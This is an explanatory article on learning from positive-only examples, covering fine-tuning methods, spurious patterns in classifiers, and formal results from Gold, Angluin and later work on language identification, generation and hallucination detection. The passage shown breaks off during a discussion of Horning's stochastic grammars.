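# Learning from Positive-Only Examples and the Persistence of Spurious Patterns in Models

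## What positive-only training is and how a wrong rule can survive it

Positive-only training means fitting a machine-learning model to examples of what it should produce, without ever marking an output as wrong. Much of the training behind language models and a good deal of robot learning work this way. Developers collect text, answers or recorded actions that they take to be correct, then adjust the model until it gives them a high probability. The model ends up with a general rule, or hypothesis, that usually nobody has written down. This rule may be wrong because it covers too little or too much, or because it follows a feature that merely happened to accompany the right answers. Because children seem to learn to speak with little correction, linguists and psychologists have long asked whether more correct examples can fix a wrong rule, and people who train models now face the same question.

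### Learning from examples alone

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this next-token prediction as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a sample. The paper compares it with a different learning problem in which every statement is labeled "valid" or "error", whereas pretraining text has no such labels.

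Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller collection of prompts with answers attached. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the tokens of the given answer up to position *t*, training makes this sum over the *T* tokens of the whole answer small:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum is near zero when the model assigns each token of the answer a probability near one, given the tokens before it. The formula includes no other answer. Other answers lose probability because all the probabilities add up to one, but nobody has judged them, and an excellent alternative can lose as much probability as a terrible one.

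Behaviour cloning applies positive-only training to actions. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm while a recorder stores the sensor readings together with the person's actions. The model then learns to predict each action from the readings, and training treats every recorded action as correct.

In distillation, a student model learns to match either the text a teacher model writes or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also cover the alternatives the teacher didn't write, but a low probability doesn't mean that an alternative is wrong.

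Rejection fine-tuning samples a model's own attempts and trains on the good ones. *Aryabhata* (2025), which trains a language model for the mathematics paper of an Indian engineering entrance exam, samples four worked solutions to each question, keeps those whose final answer matches the known one, and fine-tunes on them with the loss given above. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which trains a model for robots and other physical agents, also samples four candidates per query. It uses the roughly one million examples left after filtering to train a fresh model from an earlier checkpoint, which makes the procedure similar to distillation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that when there is no answer key, a preference model trained on human choices between pairs of responses can pick the best of several responses to use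 as ordinary fine-tuning data.

In all these variants, a person or program identifies the wrong answers, and the procedure uses that information only to delete them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a checker scores it, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. *SRFT* (2025) observes that with rewards of +1 and −1, the objective splits into two parts. The first has the same structure as supervised fine-tuning and raises the likelihood of correct answers, while the second lowers the likelihood of incorrect ones. Positive-only training keeps only the first part.

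The boundary is a little less sharp than that suggests. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses a procedure that samples from the model until it has a fixed number of correct answers, then makes a supervised update on them. On average, this update follows the gradient of the logarithm of the model's probability of answering correctly. Since the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, raising the first must lower the total probability of wrong answers, even though the model is never trained directly on a wrong answer. A version with a fixed number of samples skips the question when none of them is correct.

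### Two meanings of "negative"

The literature uses the word "negative" in two nearly opposite senses. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a model's own wrong answers "negative samples". Rejection fine-tuning discards these, but their method keeps them and weights the loss on each answer by its reward. Simply multiplying the loss by the reward makes training collapse. In the formula above, the loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so when a negative reward flips its sign, training can lower the loss without limit by pushing the probability of a wrong answer towards zero. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses "negative" in much the same way, and compares reinforcement on correct answers alone with reinforcement on wrong answers alone.

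Elsewhere the word refers to a wrong answer or failed attempt that the model learns to *imitate*, usually in the hope that it still contains something useful. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely. A claim that "negative data helps" can therefore mean that a model improved because training made its mistakes less likely, or that it improved while learning to imitate mistakes. A reader who confuses the two will draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence.

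From here on, a negative example is one that training marks as wrong and makes less likely. An incorrect demonstration is a wrong answer that the model learns to imitate. Training treats it like any other positive example, because "positive" describes how developers present an example, not whether it is right.

### How a learned rule can differ from the true one

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum illustrates the problem with a number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The learner sees a few accepted numbers, but never a rejected one, and has to work out which others the program would accept. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people think of the multiples of 10. Tenenbaum points out that the examples do not imply this, since "multiples of 5" and "even numbers" fit them equally well.

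Suppose that the true rule is indeed "multiples of 10", which covers ten numbers, and that a learner has settled on something else.

| Learned rule | Wrongly left out | Wrongly included | Positive examples that refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 20 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | None | Any of the five left out |
| Even numbers | None | 40 numbers, such as 2, 36 and 98 | None |
| Multiples of 20 or of 25 | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 25, 75 | Any of the four left out |
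| Odd numbers | All ten | All 50 odd numbers | Any at all |

"Multiples of 20" is too narrow, and the number 30 is enough to refute it. "Even numbers" is over-general, but every multiple of 10 is even, so no positive example can contradict it. A learner who drops a rule only when an example contradicts it will still wrongly include 40 numbers after seeing all ten multiples of 10.

If the correct rule is "multiples of 10", then "multiples of 20 or of 25" is wrong in two ways, because it leaves out numbers such as 30 and includes numbers such as 25. Positive examples can reveal only the first error. The number 30 shows that the rule fails, but not what should replace it. A learner who extends the rule to cover each omission arrives at "multiples of 10 or of 25", which still includes 25 and 75 and which no further positive example can refute. Another learner might replace the whole rule with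 "multiples of 10" because it is simpler. This rule is correct, but the learner would have reached it through a preference for simple rules, since none of the examples rules out 25.

Steven Pinker's chapter *Language Acquisition* describes the same four cases for a child learning English. A child who says both "we broke it" and "we breaked it" has an over-general grammar. Hearing adults say "broke" doesn't correct the error, because the child's grammar already allows "broke". Children do stop making such errors, which makes language learning an interesting test case.

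Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, describes feedback of this kind as one-sided, because the learner accumulates positive evidence but is never explicitly corrected. Language models for programming learn from valid programs in this way, though Zhao adds that compilers and test suites also help to filter their training data. He holds that a wrong hypothesis cannot survive one-sided feedback indefinitely, because contradicting evidence will eventually refute it. This is true of rules that leave out valid cases, but no positive example contradicts a rule that is too broad, such as "even numbers". Zhao himself grants, in his account of the classical theory, that positive examples cannot separate two languages when one contains the other. There are proofs about which families of rules have this problem, but the results can differ when probability is involved. *Identification of Probabilities*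 (2017) argues that a learner can identify a probability distribution from positive instances alone.

It also matters who picks the examples. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, discuss an experiment in which people had to discover a rule about triples of numbers, starting from the triple 2, 4, 6. They could propose other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fit the rule, which was "increasing numbers". Somebody who guesses "increasing by 2" and proposes only triples that fit that guess, such as 6, 8, 10, always hears yes, because the guess is too narrow and every triple that fits it also fits the true rule. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too broad, and proposing 1, 3, 5 would show that it was wrong.

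There are two ways to check a rule. Testing it on known members of the target set reveals only what it wrongly excludes, while checking examples generated from the rule reveals only what it wrongly includes and requires a checker that can reject them. Supervised fine-tuning provides known members. In reinforcement learning, the model generates examples and learns from the rejections. In rejection fine-tuning, the model also generates examples and a checker rejects some, but the rejected examples are discarded before training.

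### When two rules agree on all the training data

The number game assumes that the learner might well be shown examples on which the rules differ. Training data often contain no such examples. Suppose a classifier, a program that assigns one of several labels to a picture, is trained on pictures in which every cow stands on grass and no other picture contains grass. The rules "a cow-shaped animal means cow" and "grass means cow" then give the same label to every training picture. They give different labels only to pictures such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. The grass is a spurious pattern, meaning that it holds throughout the training data but isn't part of what makes an animal a cow.

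Trained networks make both mistakes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow in an unexpected place such as a beach, and one that might label a lush hillside with no animals "a herd of grazing sheep". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used photographs from twenty camera traps, which are automatic cameras fixed in place, so the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera. The error rate was 19.06% at locations that appeared in training and 41.04% at new ones. Light and camera angle also change with location, so spurious patterns may not explain the whole gap.

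*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 15% of strong image classifiers' errors on man-made objects to spurious correlations. For example, a ski mask and the Alps can lead a classifier to label a picture "ski" when it contains no skis. The method attributes an error to spurious correlation if the wrong label and a correct one often occur together in the dataset. This is reasonable evidence of a spurious correlation, but it doesn't show that the context caused the mistake.

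A photo of a cow on sand, labeled "cow", is a counterexample to the rule "grass means cow", because the spurious pattern and the true rule disagree on it. It is also an ordinary positive example. So when a model has learned a bad rule, sometimes its training data lacked variety among the correct examples rather than negative examples.

The repair can be incomplete, as the number game suggests. The rule "grass or a cow-shaped animal means cow" fits the cow on sand but still mislabels an empty meadow as a cow. A picture of an empty meadow labeled "meadow" refutes the rule. That picture is a positive example for a classifier with a label for everything, because "meadow" is the correct answer, but it would have to be a negative example for a learner that only ever receives pictures of cows.

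The same is true of language models, which learn answers to prompts. If a prompt has only one right answer, an example of that answer is evidence against all the others. But many prompts, such as a request for a short story, have many acceptable answers. One good answer is then little evidence about whether a different one is acceptable, so over-general rules can survive.

### Three questions to keep apart

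A model may keep making a mistake after training on good examples because of the data, the training method or the quality of the examples. The evidence on positive-only training is confusing mostly because researchers have studied different questions.

Before training, one can check whether the data can refute the wrong rule by looking for an example on which the rule fails. No positive example can refute "even numbers", but a single picture would refute "grass means cow" if the dataset included it.

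*Does the training method use the refutation?* A single counterexample refutes a rule in logic, but it may not remove the rule from a model trained on the loss given earlier, because that training lowers an average over many examples. If one cow picture in ten thousand shows sand, the grass rule still does very well on the other 9,999, and a large model may memorise the exception. The number of counterexamples needed to remove a rule has to be found by experiment. A method can also discard the relevant information before training begins. *Aryabhata* excluded 31,470 questions from fine-tuning because none of the four sampled solutions to each reached the right answer. It kept them for the reinforcement-learning stage, where the failures could be used.

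The examples themselves may be wrong. Suppose the true rule is "multiples of 10", but 36 is mistakenly included in the list of accepted numbers. This example contradicts the true rule but fits the wrong rule "even numbers", so a learner that follows the evidence will switch to the wrong rule. The more strictly a method rejects contradicted rules, the more surely this happens. Kalai and colleagues assume that a large text corpus contains errors and half-truths, and expect these to raise a model's error rate. They also prove that the usual pretraining objective would lead to some errors even if the text were flawless, so cleaning the data would not eliminate all errors.

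Checking the examples can also fail, because a solution can reach the right number through a wrong step, or through two that cancel. *Aryabhata* therefore goes too far when it says that matching the final answer "ensures logical correctness". To catch lucky guesses, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours queries on which the retained solutions agree. That should remove some of them, but a mistake that the model makes every time will pass, because all the samples will agree.

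## What can be proved about learning a rule from correct examples alone

A learner that drops a rule only when an example contradicts it will never drop "even numbers" as long as all the examples are multiples of 10. Another strategy, such as preferring narrow rules, might do better. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model for studying what the best possible learner could achieve, and most proofs about learning from positive examples still use his model or a variant.

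### Gold's model

A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language is a set of strings. The strings might be English sentences or computer programs, but the proofs don't depend on what they are, so numbers serve just as well. The learner starts with a class of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the target, but not which. Learning then goes as follows:

1. An adversary picks the target from the class.
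2. The adversary presents members of the target one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats. Every member must appear eventually, and nothing else may appear.
3. After each string, the learner names a candidate. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.
4. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, so that from some point on it names the target every time.

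A learner identifies a class of languages "in the limit" if that same learner succeeds for every language in the class and every permitted presentation. This standard is lenient because there is no deadline and the learner never has to detect that it has finished. The theorems are about classes because any single language can be learned trivially by always guessing it.

### The adversary who waits

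One class of languages contains the infinite set of all multiples of 10 and every finite set of multiples of 10, such as {10} or {10, 20, 70}. A learner that always guesses the set of numbers seen so far will identify any of the finite languages, since its guess stops changing once every member has appeared. A learner that always guesses "all multiples of 10" will identify the infinite language, but no learner can identify every language in the class.

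The adversary starts by presenting 10 repeatedly. Repeating 10 forever is a permitted presentation of {10}, so a learner that never guesses {10} fails on that language. Once the learner guesses {10}, the adversary adds 20 and repeats 10 and 20 until the learner guesses {10, 20}. Then it adds 30, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current set, it fails on that finite language. If it guesses each set in turn, the adversary presents every multiple of 10, which is a permitted presentation of the infinite language, and the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses about it.

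The proof holds even if the learner has unlimited memory and computing power. It also covers the regular languages, a simple class that machines with finite memory can recognize, because this class includes all the finite languages and many infinite ones. Because of results like this, Gold's theorem has long featured in debates about how children learn to speak.

The argument also works when every candidate language is infinite. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which one candidate contains all the integers, and others contain every integer from some starting point upwards. The adversary counts up from 0 until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", then inserts −1 and continues counting until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers, yet the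 learner keeps returning to a wrong guess.

### Why labeled non-members remove the obstacle

Suppose instead that the adversary must present every string, labeled correctly as belonging to the target or not. Gold proved that a learner can then identify every countable class, meaning any class whose languages can be arranged in a numbered list. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before the target differs from it on at least one string, and the label of that string eventually rules that language out. Only finitely many languages come before the target, so the learner eventually guesses the target and keeps that guess, because the target agrees with every label.

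With positive examples alone, the same procedure can get stuck. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that if a language that strictly contains the target comes earlier on the list, the learner never gets past it. For example, if the target is "multiples of 10" and "even numbers" comes before it, the learner never reaches the target.

No learner could learn the class above from members alone, but it becomes learnable when non-members are labeled too. The learner guesses "all multiples of 10" until a multiple of 10 arrives with the label "not a member". That single label shows that the target is finite, so the learner switches to guessing the set of members seen so far. However, Gold's general theorem assumes that every non-member eventually appears, so it does not cover a training run in which only a few thousand errors are marked.

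### Tell-tale sets and the smallest language that fits

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. Her condition, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, is that every language *L* in the class has a finite "tell-tale" set *T* of its own members, such that no language *L′* in the class satisfies

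$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

This means that no candidate strictly inside *L* contains all of *T*. Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can rule out every narrower candidate inside *L* and safely guess *L*.

The class containing "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on meets the condition. The tell-tale for "multiples of 10" is {10}, because the only other languages in the class that contain 10 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 5, and each of those is larger. The adversary's class from before fails the condition, because any finite set of multiples of 10 proposed as a tell-tale for the infinite language is itself a smaller language in the class.

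Tell-tales also give the learner a way to choose its guesses. It goes down the list and guesses the first language that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a wrong language ahead of the target leaves out a member of the target, the learner rules that language out once that member appears. If the wrong language strictly contains the target, the learner never guesses it, because its tell-tale can't appear in full. Otherwise the target would be a smaller language containing that tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids.

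The learner should therefore guess the smallest language that fits the examples. It can correct a guess that is too narrow when it sees a member the guess omits, but it may never discover that a guess is too broad. In the class of multiples, the smallest such language is the set of multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor. After seeing 60 and 80, the learner guesses "multiples of 20". After also seeing 10, it changes its guess to "multiples of 10", which is also what most people choose in Tenenbaum's number game.

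Choosing the smallest language that fits the examples works only for some classes of languages. A class may contain no smallest language that fits, or several, none of which contains another. If the class includes every finite set, the smallest language that fits is always the list of examples itself, so the learner memorises and never generalises. A learner can identify the right rule from positive examples only if something else has already excluded enough of the alternatives.

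### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

People who use a language model need it to write acceptable English sentences, and rarely need it to state the rules of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore change the task: after each example, the learner outputs a string that hasn't yet appeared, and from some point on every output must belong to the target language. They prove that one learner can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, including collections for which no learner can identify the target.

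The proof, like Gold's, assumes that the target language is on the list, that every string in the target eventually appears, and that no other string does. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it doesn't know which language is the target, so it can't check whether a string belongs to the target.

At step *t* the learner considers the first *t* languages and discards any that don't contain every example seen so far. A remaining language is "critical" if it is a subset of every remaining language before it. Each critical language is therefore a subset of the previous one, and the learner outputs a new string from the last.

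Suppose that the target is "multiples of 10" and that the list begins with these six languages:

1. all positive whole numbers
2. even numbers
3. multiples of 5
4. multiples of 10
5. multiples of 20
6. the numbers 10, 30, 50 and 60, together with all multiples of 40

If the learner always outputs the smallest number it can, the first six steps look like this:

| Step | Example | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
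|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 80 | Even numbers | 2 | No |
| 3 | 10 | Even numbers | 2 | No |
| 4 | 30 | Multiples of 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | Multiples of 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 6 | 40 | 10, 30, 50, 60 and multiples of 40 | 120 | Yes |

At step 3, "multiples of 5" fits the examples but isn't critical, because it doesn't lie inside "even numbers". At step 6, the learner switches from the correct language to a narrower one, and its output is still valid.

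The method works in general because only finitely many languages come before the target. The examples eventually rule out every one of these that omits a member of the target, and the rest contain the whole target. From then on the target is critical, so the last critical language is either the target or a subset of it. The learner doesn't know when it has reached this point and doesn't need to. It avoids getting stuck on "even numbers" because it always moves on to a narrower rule, whether or not an example has contradicted its current one.

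Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result for finite collections. After a fixed number of distinct examples, which is the same for every target in the collection, a learner can produce endless valid strings. No fixed number is enough to identify the target, even with two candidates. If these are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the adversary can present even-length strings for as long as it likes before the first odd-length one.

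### What validity costs in breadth

The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the learner now ignores most multiples of 10. With a longer list, it may keep shrinking its range indefinitely. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, give an absurd example in which a program that writes "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

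Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if no learner can identify a collection, no generator can achieve both validity and breadth on it. A generator has breadth if the strings it could output eventually include every unseen member of the target. The theorem requires that one can compute whether a given generator could ever output a given string. They prove that this condition holds for any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each token, which covers language models.

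To prove this, suppose a generator had both breadth and validity. Its possible outputs, together with the examples, would then make up exactly the target. A learner could identify the target by comparing this set with each candidate, string by string, which contradicts the starting assumption. If the learner also receives labeled non-members, a generator can have both properties for every countable collection.

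The theorem rules out complete coverage but allows partial coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for every countable collection, an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei eventually outputs at least half of the target's strings, measured along a fixed ordering. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can present the other half first and the generator is not allowed to repeat those strings.

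This figure counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run, during which it keeps revising itself. A developer who releases a trained model cares more about what one version could produce. Mehrotra and colleagues report that, by that measure, every valid generator for some countable collections repeatedly falls back towards zero coverage, although it can return to nearly complete coverage in between.

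A generator can cover much more of its target if it is allowed a small share of errors. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a generator make mistakes forever, provided that their share of its output tends to zero. They consider an adversary who permanently withholds part of the target. As the withheld share approaches the whole target, the coverage they can guarantee approaches one, while the best known guarantee for a generator that must eventually stop making mistakes approaches zero.

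### Detecting a model's errors

A developer might accept an over-general model if a second program could catch its mistakes. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when such a program can exist. Their detector receives a presentation of the target language, which stands for all true statements, and can check whether any given string is a possible output of the model. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model could output anything outside the target.

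They prove that a detector trained on positive examples exists for a countable collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify that collection. If identification is possible, the detector identifies the target language and then searches the model's outputs for strings outside it. Conversely, any detector can be used to build a learner. The learner takes each candidate language that contains all the examples so far and passes it to the detector as if it were the set of a model's outputs. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that is missing a string from the target, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains a string outside it. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests.

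If the detector instead receives every string with a correct label, a very simple method works for any countable collection. The detector reports an error as soon as it finds a string labeled "false" among the model's possible outputs, and it never uses the true statements.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their negative result with the class "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2" and so on, and wrongly claim that no detector exists for it. The class has tell-tales, so by their own theorem a detector exists. It takes the greatest common divisor of the examples and checks for outputs that this number doesn't divide. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.

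They also conclude that expert feedback, especially negative examples, is "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detection. Their proofs support the weaker claim that positive examples aren't enough for most collections and a complete set of labels is enough for all of them. Other kinds of extra information might also be enough. Their detector must also decide whether a model could *ever* produce a falsehood, which is a different task from checking one answer against a reference book or estimating how often a model is wrong.

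### Wrong and missing examples

All the results so far assume clean data. If a single 25 appears by mistake among the multiples of 10, the greatest-common-divisor learner switches to "multiples of 5" and never switches back. A learner that knows at most one example is wrong can avoid this by waiting for a second exception before it abandons "multiples of 10". This works because exceptions would keep appearing if the target really were "multiples of 5".

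Some classes of languages can be learned from clean examples but not if even one example may be wrong. Li and colleagues consider the class in which each language contains every string except one. This class is easy to learn from clean examples, because the learner can guess that the missing string is the first one, in some fixed order, that hasn't yet appeared. But if the presentation may contain one wrong string, a list of all strings is a permitted presentation of every language in the class, so no learner can tell the languages apart.

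Generation tolerates wrong examples better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can fail after one wrong string, because that string may lead it to discard the target. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that other algorithms can generate validly from every countable collection as long as the share of contaminated examples tends to zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many wrong strings and the adversary leaves out members of the target. They also prove that if the share doesn't tend to zero, no algorithm can do this for some collections.

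If a constant share of the examples is wrong, a learner can go on making mistakes forever. Suppose there are ten candidate languages, one for each digit, and each contains all positive whole numbers except those ending in its digit. The adversary presents 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever language is the target, this sequence includes all its members, and 10% of the examples are wrong. At least one final digit must appear infinitely often in the learner's outputs. If the target excludes numbers ending in that digit, the learner never stops making mistakes. Using languages that each exclude a two-digit ending lowers the share of errors to 1%, a three-digit ending lowers it to 0.1%, and so on, so no fixed error rate above zero is low enough for every collection of languages.

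The wrong numbers have this effect because they are all of one kind and look as regular as the right ones. A learner faces the same difficulty when a person demonstrating a task always makes the same mistake.

Omissions alone interfere less with generation. Mehrotra and colleagues note that, for countable collections, a learner can still generate validly however many members the adversary leaves out, provided that infinitely many remain. For any number *i*, however, *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) constructs an uncountable collection from which a learner can generate with *i* omissions but not with *i* + 1.

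Contamination harms breadth much more easily than validity. If infinitely many examples are contaminated, however sparsely, no generator can guarantee covering a positive share of the target for every countable collection. Mehrotra and colleagues recover this guarantee when the share of contamination tends to zero and the adversary must keep close to a fixed order from easy strings to hard ones. They suggest that showing models easier material first may help them cope with messy web data, but their theorem is about an abstract ordering, so only experiments on real models could confirm this.

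### Pairs with exactly one correct member

Li and colleagues study evidence that lies between unlabeled and labeled strings. The learner receives pairs of strings and is told that exactly one string in each pair belongs to the target language, but not which one. Every member of the target must appear in some pair, but non-members need not all appear. The class of possible target languages must be countable, and each language in it must contain at least one string and exclude at least one.

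With clean data, such pairs are less useful than plain positive examples. Suppose the two candidates are {*a*₁, *a*₂, …} and {*b*₁, *b*₂, …}, with no strings in common. One positive example identifies the target, but the pairs (*a*₁, *b*₁), (*a*₂, *b*₂) and so on fit both candidates, however many the learner sees. Li and colleagues prove that any class identifiable from clean pairs is also identifiable from clean positive examples, but that the converse is false.

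When the data contain errors, pairs sometimes work better than positive examples. In the earlier class, where each language lacks one string, every correct pair must include the missing string, since it is the only non-member. A learner can therefore count how many pairs omit each string and look for the one omitted least often. This works for any finite number of false pairs, even if the learner doesn't know the number, whereas a single false example was enough to make the class unlearnable from positive examples. But if the permitted number of false pairs grows without limit, however slowly, the adversary can make any two languages indistinguishable.

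These theorems don't cover the usual preference data for language models, in which an annotator says which of two answers is better. Li and colleagues treat that as a different kind of signal because it orders the two answers.

### How much of this applies to real models

An obvious objection is that practical learners face none of these conditions. Nobody arranges training data to trick the model, training ends after a finite time, real statements don't divide neatly into members and non-members, and language models work with probabilities. Gold's theorem is also about learners that must be able to learn every language in a class, whereas a neural network needs to learn only the languages that people actually use. A network also has built-in preferences for some rules over others, which the theorem doesn't identify.

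The waiting adversary needs to control the order of the examples, but an overly broad rule can fit them in any order. Every multiple of 10 is consistent with "even numbers", so shuffling the data doesn't create a contradiction. Correction has to come from a restricted set of candidate rules, a preference among them, an assumption about how the examples were chosen, or a label that marks something as wrong.

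Allowing unlimited time strengthens the negative results, since a learner that fails with endless data would also fail with less, but it weakens the positive ones, because "eventually" may mean after a trillion examples. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) addresses this by counting a generator's mistakes instead of the time until its last one. The algorithm gives each candidate a weight and outputs the new string whose containing candidates have the most total weight. When the next example arrives, the weights of candidates that don't contain it drop to zero, and the weights of surviving candidates that didn't contain the previous output double. Every mistake therefore doubles the target's weight, while the total never exceeds its starting value. With *N* candidates of equal weight, the generator makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or 19 for a million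 candidates, though the last one may still come very late.

The assumption of exact membership is that every string is either right or wrong, which fails for a request such as "write a short story", and that the true language is among the candidates. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the second part. The learner can still look for the candidate that covers the most data, but this doesn't penalize over-general candidates, since positive examples can't reveal which strings a candidate wrongly includes. If "all strings" is a candidate, it always gets a perfect score. Generation becomes impossible in general, since for any algorithm there is a source of examples on which it is almost always wrong at infinitely many sample sizes.

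Program code comes closest to having an exact test of membership. Zhao argues that compilers keep spurious patterns out of models that write code, because they reject programs that merely look right. In Gold's terms, a compiler can easily supply labeled non-members, but the model learns from them only if somebody compiles the model's own programs and trains it on the rejections. Even then, a program that compiles may do the wrong thing.

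Probabilities change the problem most. A typical language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so in Kalavasis and colleagues' strict sense it could output almost any error. In practice, the important quantity is how much probability the errors receive. The learners in these proofs also ignore how often each example appears, whereas the training loss depends on it. However, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if no learner can identify a collection of languages from examples chosen by an adversary, none can do so from random examples either, when all the learner knows about their distribution is that the strings that can occur make up one of the candidate languages.

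## When the absence of an example counts as evidence

Kalavasis and colleagues assumed a learner who knows which strings can occur but not how often each one should. A learner who also knows the expected frequencies can learn much more from random examples. If the rule were "even numbers", then 2, 36 and 98 should eventually appear among the examples, and the longer they don't, the less likely that rule becomes. When examples that a rule makes likely never appear, their absence is implicit negative evidence against the rule, even though nobody has marked any number as wrong.

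### The size principle

In Tenenbaum's version of the number game, the computer program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. Each accepted number has the same chance every time, and repeats can occur. If a rule *h* has |*h*| members, the probability of a particular sequence *X* of *n* examples is

$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

as long as every example fits the rule. If any example doesn't fit, the probability is zero. Small rules therefore make the examples they cover more probable than large rules do, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

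Suppose the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30. "Multiples of 10" has 10 members, so it gives this sequence a probability of 1 in 10⁴, or 1 in 10,000. "Even numbers" has 50 members, so it gives a probability of 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The examples favour "multiples of 10" by 625 (5⁴) to 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies the learner's prior odds by this ratio to give the odds after seeing the examples. Suppose the learner initially thought "even numbers" 100 times as likely as "multiples of 10". After four examples, the odds are 6.25 to 1 in favour of "multiples of 10". If these are the only two candidates, "even numbers" now has a probability of about 14%, and each further multiple of 10 divides its odds by five. Its probability never reaches zero, and a single 36 would raise it to 1, because 36 is not a multiple of 10.

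The size principle works only if the learner also gives arbitrary lists a low probability from the start. Otherwise, the learner would prefer the rule "10, 30, 60 or 80 and nothing else", which has only four members, because it makes the same examples about 39 times as likely as "multiples of 10" does.

Tenenbaum tested the idea on eight people, who saw one or four example numbers and rated how likely 30 others were to belong. His model averages over 5,083 candidate rules, each weighted by its probability, and its predictions matched the ratings closely (R² = 0.91). When he replaced the size principle with a simple check of whether each rule fits the examples, R² fell to 0.74. It fell to 0.47 when he kept the size principle but always chose the smallest rule that fits, which resembles the safe strategy from Gold's setting. People don't behave that way after one example, when many rules are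 plausible. A similar experiment with photographs and made-up words gave 0.98 for the full model and 0.83 without the size principle. The experiments are small, and the number model has two adjustable parameters, but the results suggest that people draw conclusions from what they haven't been shown.

### When the examples did not come from the rule

The factor of five per example depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose that a person who likes round numbers picked 60, 80, 10 and 30 without knowing the rule, and the program answered "yes" to each. Both rules make those four answers certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, and "even numbers" remains 100 times as likely as the other rule, however many round numbers the person tries. The learner can't tell from the list of numbers alone how they were chosen.

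Even a slight doubt about the source greatly weakens the evidence from missing numbers. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1% chance that the source shows only multiples of 10 whatever the rule is. The four examples are then much more probable under "even numbers", because the source could have left out the other even numbers. The ratio drops from 625 to about 86, which is no longer enough to overcome prior odds of 100 to 1. More examples barely help, because the ratio can never rise above 100.

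Training data usually reflect the habits of their source. The scarcity of swear words in a corpus of edited newspapers, for example, reflects editors' choices more than English usage. In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates the examples itself, so the data will lack valid solution methods that the model never uses, as well as invalid ones. A learner that treats every absence as evidence against a method will conclude that those valid methods are wrong too.

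People seem to take some account of how examples were chosen. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when told explicitly that the examples came from the category itself, though even then they did so inconsistently.

### Horning's grammars

*A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969) applied the same reasoning to infinite languages. Its candidates are stochastic grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings with a probability attached to each choice. A stochastic grammar therefore determines how often each string should appear. The learner starts with a prior probability for each grammar, usually higher for shorter ones, and after each example it guesses the most probable grammar.

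One of Horning's examples uses ten strings of *a*s and *b*s, including *bb*, *aba* and *abba*. All ten contain an even number of *a*s (zero counts as even). One candidate grammar generates exactly the strings with this property. Another, the universal grammar, generates every string of *a*s and *b*s, so no example could refute it. The universal grammar is also shorter, and his prior makes it 256 times as probable as the first.

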